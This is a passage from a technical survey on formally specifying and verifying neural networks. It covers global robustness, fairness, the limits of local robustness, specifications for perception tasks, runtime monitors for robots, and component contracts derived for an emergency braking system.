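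∀x, x′. ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ∧ conf(x) > τ ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

A walk from one label to another no longer produces a contradiction if it crosses the boundary through low-confidence inputs. But the threshold τ has to be high enough to exclude some inputs. With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5, so τ = 0.5 would exclude only exact ties and the contradiction would return.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found the 2024 definition too strict. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. The 2024 definition counts this as a violation. But if the surrounding system rejects every answer below 80% confidence, the wrong answer does no harm. Their *symmetric* version therefore adds the condition conf(x′) > τ, so the property is violated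 only when the network gives different answers to the two inputs and is confident in both.

They illustrate the difference with a network that has one input x and two scores, x and 0. It chooses the first label when x is at least 0, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 away from zero. With ε = 1.5, the 2024 property fails because the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are close enough to compare but get different labels, and the confidence at 1.1 is just above 0.75. The symmetric property holds because confident inputs with different labels are more than 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 apart.

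Both versions depend on a confidence value that the network itself produces. Dividing all of a network's scores by a million changes none of its labels, but it lowers the confidence to about 0.5 when there are two labels, and further when there are more. The network then satisfies either property for any reasonable τ, because no input counts as confident. A proof of either property is therefore informative only alongside the share of real inputs whose confidence exceeds the threshold. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) computes the smallest confidence above which a classifier is robust for a given class, so the threshold does not have to be chosen in advance.

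Another repair gives the network an extra answer, ⊥, which means "cannot certify". *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label, unless at least one gets ⊥. The small classifier could meet this requirement for ε = 0.1 by answering ⊥ on a strip slightly wider than 0.1 around the boundary. A network that always answers ⊥ also meets it, so a network's usefulness depends on how often it gives a different answer. The code that decides when to answer ⊥ can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that attackers could exploit errors in earlier implementations, and presents a replacement verified in Dafny.

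### Why comparing two runs costs more

Global robustness is a hyperproperty, and a counterexample to it is a pair of inputs. The standard way to check such a property is *self-composition*, in which the verifier gives two copies of the network their own inputs and treats the pair as one larger network. The property then concerns a single run of the larger network, which is why Seshia and colleagues remark that properties of pairs are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary ones.

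In practice, verifying two copies of a network takes a lot of computation. If the network has 300 ReLUs, the two copies have 600, and the number of on/off combinations rises from about 10⁹⁰ to about 10¹⁸⁰. The input region is also much larger, since x can now be anywhere.

The bounds also get looser. For two copies of the network that computes |x₁ − x₂| on inputs between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds each output between 0 and 2. It therefore allows the outputs to differ by as much as 2, even when both copies receive the same input.

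The remedy is to track the difference between the copies directly. If each input changes by at most 0.001, then x₁ − x₂ changes by at most 0.002. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the sum of the two ReLUs changes by at most 0.004. Athavale and colleagues built their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, on a more precise form of this idea.

Confidence also complicates verification because softmax is not piecewise linear. TwoSafe replaces "confidence above τ" with the requirement that the highest score exceed every other by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. Every confident input meets this requirement, but with three or more labels some less confident inputs do too, so the tool checks slightly more inputs than it needs to.

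According to the 2026 paper, earlier tools for global robustness could handle tens of neurons at most. TwoSafe took under three seconds to prove the 2024 property at ε = 0.001 for a 500-ReLU network that uses 561 sensor inputs to recognise whether a person is walking or standing. A 300-ReLU ACAS Xu network was harder, even though TwoSafe checked only part of its input range. The proof took 182 seconds for τ = 0.99 and 6,742 seconds for τ = 0.7, and TwoSafe reached its two-hour limit for τ = 0.6. A higher threshold makes the proof easier because it leaves fewer inputs to check. These networks are still tiny compared with the largest ones on which verifiers can decide local questions.

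### Invariance and monotonicity

Global robustness fails because closeness forms chains. If a is close to b and b is close to c, then a and c must share a label even when they are far apart. Sorting the inputs into groups that don't overlap avoids the problem. Seshia and colleagues call the resulting property *semantic invariance*. Given groups X₁, X₂, …, it requires that

∀i. ∀x, x′ ∈ Xᵢ. f(x) = f(x′)

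One example is a car detector whose answer should stay the same when the car moves or changes size in the picture. Specifying which photographs should get the same answer requires a formal account of how a scene becomes pixels.

Some invariances concern the order of the inputs. Bollig considers a network that predicts how many votes a candidate will get from a group of people, given their ages. The prediction should not depend on the order of the ages. Ten people can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but a verifier only has to check that each of the nine swaps of neighbouring positions leaves the prediction unchanged, because repeated swaps can produce any order. A related property applies to networks with one output per person, such as a network that decides which hospital staff to test for an infection. Reordering the staff should reorder the decisions in the same way.

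Invariance requires all inputs in a group to get the same answer but doesn't specify which one, so a network that gives every input the same answer satisfies it. The groups can also be wrong, even when the requirement that defines them seems safe. Requiring that a one-degree turn never change a handwritten digit's label puts 6 and 9 in the same group, because 180 such turns make a 6 into a 9.

*Monotonicity* replaces "the same" with "at least as good":

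∀x, x′. x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Here x ≤ x′ might mean that two loan applicants are alike except that the second has a higher income. Most pairs of applicants are not comparable. If one has the higher income and the other has smaller debts, monotonicity does not constrain the decisions on them. It also doesn't specify how much income is enough, so a bank that refuses everybody satisfies it. Some products, such as loans reserved for people on low incomes, would need the opposite rule.

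### Individual fairness

Split an applicant's data into sensitive features s, such as sex, and the remaining features n. The strictest form of *individual fairness* is

∀s, s′, n. label(s, n) = label(s′, n)

so that changing only the sensitive features never changes the decision. A network that never receives s passes automatically, even if n includes a first name from which it can infer the applicant's sex.

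More generally, similar people should get similar decisions. Somebody has to define who is similar, and if the definition allows small differences in n, the chain argument applies again. A woman with income n must get the same answer as a man with income n + ε, who must get the same answer as a woman with income n + 2ε, and so on up the scale. The 2024 definition by Athavale and colleagues therefore covers fairness as well as robustness, using the same confidence threshold for both.

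They tested the verifier on small networks that they had trained on public data. One network predicts whether a German bank customer is a good credit risk. The verifier proved in about ten seconds that the network's decision never depends on sex alone at any confidence above 0.5, and it proved the same for age. The network classified 71% of customers correctly. Since 700 of the 1,000 people in the dataset are good risks, a network that approved everybody would be right almost as often and would also pass both fairness checks.

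Another network predicts reoffending, using data connected with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges and parole officers use. The verifier found counterexamples for sex at every confidence level. For ethnicity, it found a counterexample even at a threshold of 0.99 and took nearly three hours to prove the property at 0.999. So two defendants who differ in ethnicity and little or nothing else can get different predictions, one of them with 99% confidence. However, both defendants are hypothetical and may have combinations of features that no real person has.

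*Counterfactual fairness*, which Seshia and colleagues also list, requires that the decision would have been the same if the person's sex had been different. Other facts about the person, such as their employment history, might then differ too, so checking this property requires a causal model. *Group fairness* is a statement about probabilities that compares approval rates across a population.

### Comparing two networks, and rules from engineers

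Engineers often want to replace a large network with a smaller, faster one. Bollig writes the condition for doing so safely as

∀x ∈ R. label₁(x) = label₂(x)

where R is the set of inputs that matter. Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish equivalence of this kind from a version in which the two outputs may differ by a small amount. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give an example of the latter, with five inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs that may differ by at most 0.125.

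Neither version implies the other. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are close to scores of 0.49 and 0.51 but give the opposite label. The choice of R also matters, since Bollig's two tiny networks differ once negative inputs are allowed. An equivalence proof also doesn't show that the original network was good, because a perfect copy has the same faults.

*Domain rules* contain knowledge about the task. Specialists write them in the form P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y). One example is Property 3 of ACAS Xu, which covers an intruder straight ahead. According to *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, experts also wrote the competition's rules for networks that choose video quality or control network congestion. Such rules need inputs that have meaning by themselves, such as a distance in feet or a speed. An engineer could hardly write one about the brightness of a single pixel. The rules also place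 no requirement on the output y when P(x) is false.

### How a robust network can be wrong

Image classifiers have few domain rules, so verifiers mostly prove local robustness for them. The small classifier shows that local robustness does not imply correctness. Suppose every input above 0.5 should have the label 1, which is consistent with all five training examples. The classifier is provably robust at 0.4 with ε = 0.25, because it gives every input from 0.15 to 0.65 the label 0. The same proof therefore shows that it mislabels every input above 0.5 in that range.

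*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the same effect with real images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had published a classifier with a proof that, for at least 87% of the test images, it gives the official label to every version of the image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.4.

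Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within this limit that make people see a different digit. They used an automated method to alter 100 test images, guiding each change with the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a simple image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. They agreed almost perfectly on the originals. At the limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

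The certified classifier kept the old label for 96% of the automated images, but it agreed with people's labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but its definition of "small change" included changes that turned one digit into another.

A limit of 0.4 is very large. At 0.5, any image could be turned uniformly grey, so a classifier robust on both a 3 and a 5 would have to give the grey image two labels. But even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered images than an ordinary network did. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, though not enough to close the gap for networks trained to resist large changes.

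Choosing ε more carefully can't fully solve this, because pixel distance doesn't always match human judgement. For many pictures, some harmless change, such as a slight shift, is larger in pixel distance than the smallest change that alters the meaning. An ε large enough to cover the harmless change then also covers the change in meaning, so robustness requires a wrong answer for the altered picture.

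A better measure of distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying the images. Anyone who had one could keep a single example of each digit and label every new image by the nearest example.

### How little the neighbourhoods cover

Small neighbourhoods have the opposite weakness. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that even the two closest MNIST images of each digit were much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε that the 2021 verification competition used for these images. The neighbourhoods that a verifier can certify around the training images covered 0% of the test images, so proving robustness around every training image would prove nothing about the test images.

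Each neighbourhood also takes its label from the example at its centre. Geng and colleagues show a test image officially labelled 7 that their own method treats as a 1, and report that such images also look ambiguous to people. If a label is wrong, a check that uses it would require the network to repeat the mistake throughout the neighbourhood.

As an alternative, they specify a region by what happens inside the network. A *neural activation pattern* lists some ReLUs that must be on and some that must be off. To make one for the digit 1, they ran the training images of 1s through the network and included each ReLU that was in the same state for at least 99% of those images. A verifier then proved that the network labels every input that follows this pattern as a 1, however far it is from any training image. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1s (84%) and no test images of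 other digits.

Requiring the same state for all the training images, instead of 99% of them, puts fewer ReLUs in the pattern, so more images follow it (1,124 of the 1s, but also eight images of other digits). This looser pattern no longer guarantees the label, and the verifier found counterexamples. At 90%, the pattern has so many ReLUs that only 126 of the 1s follow it.

Geng and colleagues call the 99% pattern, to some extent, a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. That seems too strong, because the pattern comes from the network under test. The proof shows that the network treats similar internal states alike, not that the inputs are 1s. An image of static that happened to switch on the same ReLUs would also fit this definition. Results were more modest on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The researchers combined patterns with neighbourhoods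 and verified three of seven images at ten times the usual ε, each against only one wrong label.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continued this work by searching for the smallest pattern that still guarantees the label. Removing a ReLU from a pattern enlarges the region that the proof covers. Most researchers nevertheless kept using neighbourhoods. In 2025, Alberti and colleagues described research on verifying machine learning as still centred on local robustness and called for more expressive languages.

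### The case for checking robustness anyway

Alberti and colleagues also give the main reason local robustness is popular. When inputs are images or text, a full specification is often impractical or impossible to write, but local robustness is still well defined. It requires only an example, a distance and a number. Without defining what a pedestrian is, we can check that changing each pixel by 1% doesn't stop the network from detecting one.

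Robustness checks also find real errors. If two images look identical to people but the network labels them differently, at least one label is wrong, even if nobody knows which. This holds only if ε is small enough that the true label cannot change, which is easier to judge for one pair of images than for a whole neighbourhood. A counterexample is therefore often stronger evidence than a proof, because people can look at the two images and decide whether the difference matters.

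Training data alone does not make a network robust. Cordeiro and colleagues note that robustness concerns inputs outside the dataset and that even very accurate networks lack it.

Izza and Marques-Silva reject robustness certificates but value the tools that produce them. The search these tools run can also explain a decision. A user fixes some of the input features, lets the others vary, and uses the verifier to check whether the label can change. If it can't, the fixed features are sufficient for the decision. Removing features from the fixed set one at a time, but only when the label still can't change without them, leads to a set in which every feature is needed.

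## Perception tasks with no definition of a correct output

Local robustness requires a network to treat similar images alike, but it doesn't define what any image shows. For a pedestrian detector, the obvious property is that the network finds every pedestrian. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, write this property with two gaps in it:

∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

A formal specification of a pedestrian detector f has two gaps. Nobody can exactly describe the set of images that a street camera could produce. Nor can anyone formally define the property Φ, that f found all the pedestrians in an image x, because it depends on where the pedestrians are, which is what f is built to determine.

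Sorting doesn't have this problem because checking that a list is in order is much easier than putting it in order. When a question has only two possible answers, finding the right one is about as easy as checking it. A program that could check answers to "does this image show a pedestrian?" could find the right one by trying "yes" and then "no". A network would then be useful only if it were faster or smaller than that program, as with ACAS Xu.

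Seshia and colleagues call it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for such a specification.

### Human performance as the reference

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that a change to an image not affect a network's answer if it doesn't affect people's answers. They used a checklist of computer vision hazards to help choose the eight kinds of change they studied: colour shifts, colour jitter, contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, noise and JPEG compression.

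To measure the size of a change, they use a formula for perceived image quality called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which equals 1 when an altered image is as good as the original. The visual change Δ is 1 − VIF, or 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the image. This puts frost and blur on the same scale. Each kind of change then has two properties:

- *Correctness-preservation*: on altered images with Δ ≤ t_c, the network is at least as accurate as on the originals.
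- *Prediction-preservation*: on altered images with Δ ≤ t_p, the network keeps its original label at least as often as it does under the smallest changes. Checking this doesn't require correct labels.

The limits t_c and t_p come from an experiment with about 2,000 people. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same image. On the main dataset, Hu and colleagues collected 80,000 judgements, half of them on altered images. They set each limit at the amount of change where people's accuracy or consistency fell significantly. For frost, t_c was 0.84 and t_p was 0.91, while for colour jitter both were 0.48. Many changes within these limits are easy to see, whereas most robustness checks use changes that people barely notice.

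They then tested 13 image classifiers on samples of altered images, so the verdicts are statistical, not proofs. No classifier could be shown with 95% confidence to meet the requirements, but some may still meet them. ResNet50, a widely used network, was 0.45 percentage points less accurate on noisy images than on the originals, but the standard deviation of that estimate was 0.61 points, so there may have been no real drop. Other shortfalls were much larger, and one network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes of contrast. Results can also differ between the two properties. Under JPEG compression, one network ranked second of seven for correctness-preservation and last for prediction-preservation.

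The requirement now rests partly on the claims that VIF measures what people notice and that a glance of 200 milliseconds is a fair standard for the system. The limits apply only to one task and one kind of image. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much less sharp, both frost limits were 0.61. The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. With fewer judgements, people's accuracy has to fall further before the drop is statistically significant, which raises the limit and makes the requirement stricter.

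Both properties compare a network's results on altered images with its own results on the originals. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 satisfies correctness-preservation because it correctly classifies one third of the original images and one third of the brightened or darkened ones. A network that classifies every image as a car satisfies both properties, much as the empty list satisfied the ordering property. To rule out such a network, engineers need a separate accuracy requirement, which depends on labels that people have given to individual images.

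### A simulator as the specification

Car makers already train and test networks on artificial images. A simulator starts from a description s of a scene, which lists the road, the weather, and the number and positions of the pedestrians, and computes an image g(s). The description contains the information that the pixels lack, so a property can refer to it:

∀s ∈ S. Φ(s, f(g(s)))

S is the set of all scenes the simulator can describe. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, concludes that in such cases the simulator can serve as the formal specification.

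Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose splitting the driving software into a perception part p, which recovers the scene from the image, and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. The property for perception is

∀s ∈ S. ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

which means that the recovered description is always within ε of the true one. Engineers could prove this once and then combine the same perception part with different reasoning parts for different countries' traffic rules. They could also leave out irrelevant details, such as decoration, and require only the number and positions of the pedestrians.

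The formula also needs an exception for whatever the camera can't see. If a lorry completely hides a pedestrian, the image is the same as it would be without the pedestrian, so the network gives the same output for both scenes. That output can't be within ε of both scenes' descriptions if the descriptions are more than 2ε apart. Somebody also has to define how much of a person must be visible before the network has to report them.

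A proof would cover every scene the simulator can generate, including ones that no tester thought of, but it would apply only to simulated pedestrians. To extend the result to real pedestrians, Girard-Satabin and colleagues assume that the simulator's images are realistic enough and that its scenes are varied enough to cover the situations the car will meet. The verifier also needs a logical description of the simulator, which is a large program. Their tool translates neural networks into formulas for standard solvers, but they left translating simulators to future work.

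The paper's demonstration is very small. The simulator draws obstacles as single white pixels on a black grid, and the network should output "change direction" whenever a white pixel lies in the bottom half. The paper leaves the results for a later version. Even a successful proof would show little about perception because, as the researchers acknowledge, this example has an exact definition of an obstacle.

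Seshia and colleagues use scene descriptions for a weaker property, *semantic robustness*. With R as the renderer, the program that turns descriptions into images, it is

∀s, s′. s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

so similar scenes must produce similar outputs. Moving a car slightly or repainting it can take the image far outside the usual pixel neighbourhood, but in the scene description it may change only one or two numbers.

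The chain argument against global robustness can apply here too. A simulated pedestrian can walk away from the camera one centimetre at a time until no pixel shows them. If the output is yes or no, it must change at some step, and that step violates the property.

Researchers have mostly used the definition to search for failures. If the renderer is differentiable, a program can calculate how each pixel responds to a small change in the scene, and the search can use this to find changes to the scene description that increase the network's error. Seshia gives an example from 2019 in which researchers applied this method to SqueezeDet, an object-detection network, using simulated street scenes. Seshia and colleagues described the early work on scene descriptions as very preliminary.

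### Concepts from a vision-language model

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid building a simulator by writing properties in terms of everyday concepts. One example is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

If the network labels an image "truck", the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than the concept "ears". This property concerns the reasons for the label and doesn't require the label to be right.

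The meaning of "wheels" comes from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns any image or text into a list of 512 numbers, called an *embedding*. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its matching caption point in similar directions. The strength of "wheels" in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and the average embedding of many captions that mention wheels.

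Analysing CLIP and the network together would take too much computation. The network under test, a ResNet18, also turns an image into an embedding of 512 numbers, from which a final linear layer chooses one of ten labels. Mangal and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map, plus a constant, to translate ResNet18's embeddings into CLIP's. Comparing two concepts then takes only linear conditions, and a solver decides each property within seconds without analysing the layers that process the pixels.

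The properties came from RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in which people had marked 18 attributes, such as wheels, wings and tails. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 properties of the form "relevant > irrelevant". The ten classes together have 522. Mangal and colleagues tried to verify only those that held for over 95% of the training images.

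They also needed a precondition, since most possible inputs are not meaningful images. For each class, they took the embeddings of the images that ResNet18 assigns to it and drew a box covering the range of values in each dimension. They also tried smaller boxes around groups of images that the network seems to process the same way. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. Of the 21 smaller boxes for trucks and cars, three satisfied every property, and each of those contained only one point. When they used CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found counterexamples in every region they tried.

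These counterexamples are hard to interpret because each is a list of 512 numbers inside the box, and there may be no photograph that produces it. Mangal and colleagues suspect that this is true of many violations. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every image whose embedding falls inside the box, but the boxes for which verification fully succeeded were too small to be useful.

### Temporal logic over embeddings

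Specifications for robots need properties about the order of events, such as "if the gripper is holding an object, it doesn't drop it before reaching the box". Temporal logic can express the order, but something must decide from the camera image whether the gripper is holding anything. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) have an engineer supply one or more reference images of the situation. The predicate "the gripper is holding an object" is then true when the embedding of the current image is within a distance ε of the embedding of at least one reference image.

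The usual operators then combine these predicates. For example, F(A ∧ F B) means that the robot reaches situation A and is in situation B at that moment or later. In one of the researchers' examples, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, ε is 0.409, and the property is that this situation always holds. The distances at four successive moments are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The property holds at the first three moments and fails at the fourth, when the robot has grasped the object.

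This method is a *runtime monitor*, which evaluates a single run while it happens. A verdict of yes therefore applies only to what has happened so far in that run.

Kapoor and colleagues choose ε using recorded runs in which they know at each moment whether the predicate should be true. One method is to choose the ε with the best F1 score, which combines precision (how often the predicate is right when it returns true) with recall (the fraction of true cases it detects). The other method limits missed detections. For each recorded run, they find the largest distance among the moments when the predicate should be true. With 40 runs and a permitted failure rate of 10%, ε is the 37th smallest of these distances. If a new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, the predicate then has at least a 90% chance of detecting every true moment in it.

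This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and an ε so large that the predicate is always true would satisfy it. A false alarm can also be more dangerous than a missed true case. A large ε is cautious for "the robot is near the obstacle", but for "the robot has reached its goal", it leads the monitor to report success too early. In a test with a simulated car, the second method raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the zone the car had to avoid, recall fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92.

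The F1 scores varied widely between tasks (1 is perfect):

| Task | Source of the true answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car reaches a goal | Car's position | 0.85 |
| Simulated car enters a forbidden zone | Car's position | 0.80 |
| Simulated robot stacks blocks | Simulator | 0.90 |
| Simulated robot sorts blocks by colour | Simulator | 0.59 |
| Simulated robot picks up and places an object | Simulator | 0.96 |
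| Real robots, five tasks with several steps | Gripper sensor or manual labels | 0.81 (average) |
| Real robot is holding an object | Gripper sensor | 0.67 |
| Real robot has released an object | Gripper sensor | 0.26 |

Kapoor and colleagues also asked Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model from 2024, whether the robot had completed each step of the five real tasks. The model averaged 0.39, though it did better than the monitor on the longest task.

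The predicate for a released object had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.16. It agreed with the gripper sensor on 16% of the frames, so it must have been true almost all the time. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. They report that the monitor still identified the correct order, holding and then releasing, in every episode. But they had selected episodes that contained this sequence, and a release predicate that was always true would have given the same result in any episode where the monitor detected holding before the end. The result is therefore weak evidence that the monitor can track the order of events.

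### Using one unverified network to judge another

CLIP and the monitor's encoder are trained networks that nobody has verified. If CLIP represents wheels incorrectly, a correct proof about its "wheel" concept may be unrelated to actual wheels.

Mangal and colleagues accept that their proofs are sound only relative to the meaning CLIP gives the concepts. They reply that they use only concepts CLIP represents well, that larger models should represent more concepts well, and that they checked the concepts statistically. For each class, they measured the share of test images that satisfied each expected property. For trucks, the shares were high for all properties except those involving the attribute "text".

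This check is weaker than it looks because it tests whole classes. A model that recognised trucks and then reported every typical feature of a truck, whether or not the photograph showed it, would pass perfectly. For such a model, the property predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears would mean little more than that two classifiers agree about trucks.

Translating ResNet18's embeddings into CLIP's adds another problem, because the concept strengths come from the embedding of the network under test. ResNet18 labelled one test photograph of a plane "ship". CLIP classified the photograph correctly when given it directly, but also chose "ship" when given ResNet18's translated embedding. Similarly, if ResNet18 labelled a dog "truck", the translated embedding might score high for wheels, and the property would hold despite the dog's ears. This is reasonable for explaining what the network has detected, but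 not for specifying what the picture shows.

Kapoor and colleagues have a stronger reply, which is that the usual way to monitor a robot's camera also relies on learned components. Engineers train a separate detector for each concept, and every detector can make mistakes. With reference images, they at least don't have to build a new detector for each new concept. Kapoor and colleagues also measured the errors against information independent of the encoder, such as the simulator's record of positions. An unverified instrument with a known error rate can be useful, as long as it operates under the conditions in which that rate was measured. They acknowledge that performance depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant situations, and that people can't yet fully interpret the predicates. If the robot and the monitor use the same encoder, one misleading image could also cause errors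 in both.

None of these methods defines "pedestrian" or "truck" independently of people, simulators and other models. Even the simulators and models depend on human judgement, since programmers decide what a simulated pedestrian looks like and CLIP learned from captions that people wrote. The gripper sensor comes closest, because it let Kapoor and colleagues define "holding" as a reading above 0.5, without using an image. No comparable sensor can detect whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. However, instruments can measure the distance between a car and the object in front of it, and Seshia recommends starting with a property of the whole vehicle for this kind of task.

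## Specifying the whole system and deriving what the component must do

Seshia and colleagues suggest that a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary. They would specify the whole system, or at least a part that contains the component and that people can describe precisely. The distance formula with its margin Δ is enough to specify emergency braking, and it has no terms for the neural network, its images or its outputs.

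Engineers still need to know how good the detector has to be. They can work this out from the formula, the physics of braking and the design of the controller.

### Working back from the car to the detector

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and must stop at least 2 m short of it. The brakes take hold 0.5 s after the camera takes a picture, then slow the car by 8 m/s every second. The car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes take hold and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m while braking. Adding the 2 m margin gives 37 m, so the car must be at least 37 m from the obstacle when the camera takes the picture that triggers the brakes.

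If the detector can overstate distances by up to 10%, it may report an obstacle 37 m away as 40.7 m away. The controller therefore has to brake whenever the reported distance is 40.7 m or less.

The detector may also miss the obstacle. At ten pictures a second, the car moves 2 m between pictures, so it gets 2 m closer to the obstacle with each miss. The camera may also take a picture just before the car reaches the critical distance, in which case the car travels almost 2 m past that point before the next picture. To allow for this delay and three misses in a row, the 37 m has to become 45 m, and the trigger becomes a reported 49.5 m.

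This gives each component a *contract*, a statement of what it may assume and what it must guarantee in return:

- *Detector:* for any obstacle in the car's path within 45 m, it never misses more than three pictures in a row, and it never reports more than 1.1 times the true distance.
- *Controller:* assuming that the detector does this, it brakes as soon as the reported distance is 49.5 m or less, and keeps braking until the car stops.

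The detector's contract differs from a demand for high accuracy. A detector that misses every second picture can satisfy it, while one that misses only 1% of pictures violates it if four of the misses come in a row near an obstacle. Confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian doesn't violate it. The contract also depends on speed, because the 37 m would be about 13 m at 10 m/s and 73 m at 30 m/s.

The contract doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that always reports an obstacle 1 m ahead satisfies it too. Engineers can derive a limit on false alarms in a similar way from the requirement that the car eventually arrives.

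Conditions such as "three pictures in a row" concern the order of events. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a past-time temporal logic whose predicates stand for events. In such a logic, the limit on misses could be written as "at no time has the detector missed an obstacle within 45 m in all of the last four pictures".

### The word "obstacle"

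The derivation has replaced "detect every pedestrian" with numbers, but both the contract and the original formula still refer to obstacles or objects. A car should stop for a child or a fallen tree, and probably not for a plastic bag or a cloud of steam. A real road doesn't come with a list of objects, as a simulator does, so someone has to decide what counts as an obstacle. This is easier than defining "pedestrian", since the car only needs to know whether to stop, but it is still partly a question of perception.

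In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) split a similar requirement, that pedestrians can cross the road safely, into three parts. The perception component must always detect a pedestrian crossing, the braking component must always brake for one, and the environment must make the crossing visible. They write the argument as D, S ⊨ R, which means that, given the assumptions D about the environment, the specification S of the machine satisfies the stakeholders' requirement R.

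They then searched for counterexamples in a driving simulator by varying the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, as well as the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather. For each failure, engineers can change the machine, the requirement or the assumptions. Bennaceur and colleagues treat extreme fog as a reason to state the assumptions more carefully. This is reasonable for fog, but engineers could "repair" the failures with children in the same way, by assuming that no children cross the road. The next section discusses how to judge such assumptions.

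### Finding the detector errors that matter

Some situations are dangerous whatever the detector does. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a child steps out 20 m ahead, even a perfect detector can't prevent a violation, because the car needs 25 m to stop after the brakes take hold. In other situations, the car is so slow or so far away that an error does no harm.

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) use this to search for failures of an emergency braking system, which must always keep the car more than 5 m from the obstacle ahead. There are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, far too many to search. They first run the simulation without the network, once with a detector that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. They focus on situations where the car is safe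 with the first detector but unsafe with the second.

Next, they look for images from these situations that the real network misclassifies. They put each error back into the simulation to check whether it leads to a violation. Seshia shows two errors that this method found in Inception-v3, a well-known image classifier, one harmless and one a real hazard.

This method finds counterexamples but doesn't produce proofs. A search of the selected situations may miss dangerous images. The method may also miss whole situations, because a detector that keeps switching between right and wrong could in principle cause a failure where one that is always right or always wrong would not.

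### A proof in three steps

Cordeiro and colleagues describe what a full proof would involve. A program s contains a network f. Before the network runs, a function e turns meaningful quantities, such as speeds, into the list of numbers that the network expects. Afterwards, a function u turns the network's output back into something meaningful. The proof has three steps:

1. Ξ(f)
2. ∀g. Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
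3. ∀h. Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))

The expression u ∘ g ∘ e means "apply e, then g, then u". The *network property* Ξ concerns only lists of numbers, the *solution property* Φ concerns the network together with its conversions, and the *program property* Ψ concerns the whole program. Steps 2 and 3 hold for any network that satisfies Ξ, so engineers who retrain the network only need to repeat step 1.

As an example, suppose a small network decides when to brake, and an accurate sensor supplies the distance ten times a second. The function e divides the speed by 40 and the distance by 200, so that both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The function u turns a positive output into the command "brake". For a car whose top speed is 20 m/s, the three properties could be:

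- *Network property:* f(a, b) > 0 for every a from 0 to 0.5 and every b from 0 to 0.195.
- *Solution property:* at any speed up to 20 m/s and any distance up to 39 m, the command is "brake".
- *Program property:* a car that starts more than 39 m from a stationary obstacle is never moving within 2 m of it.

A neural network verifier can handle the first step, which has only two inputs and a simple box. The second step converts units. The third uses the braking calculation, adding 2 m to the 37 m because the car moves between readings.

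The second step is easy to get wrong, even though it looks trivial. If the program on the car divided distances by 100 instead of 200, an obstacle 39 m away would reach the network as 0.39, far outside the box. The network property would still be true, but it would cover only obstacles up to 19.5 m away. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between meaningful quantities and the network's numbers the *embedding gap*.

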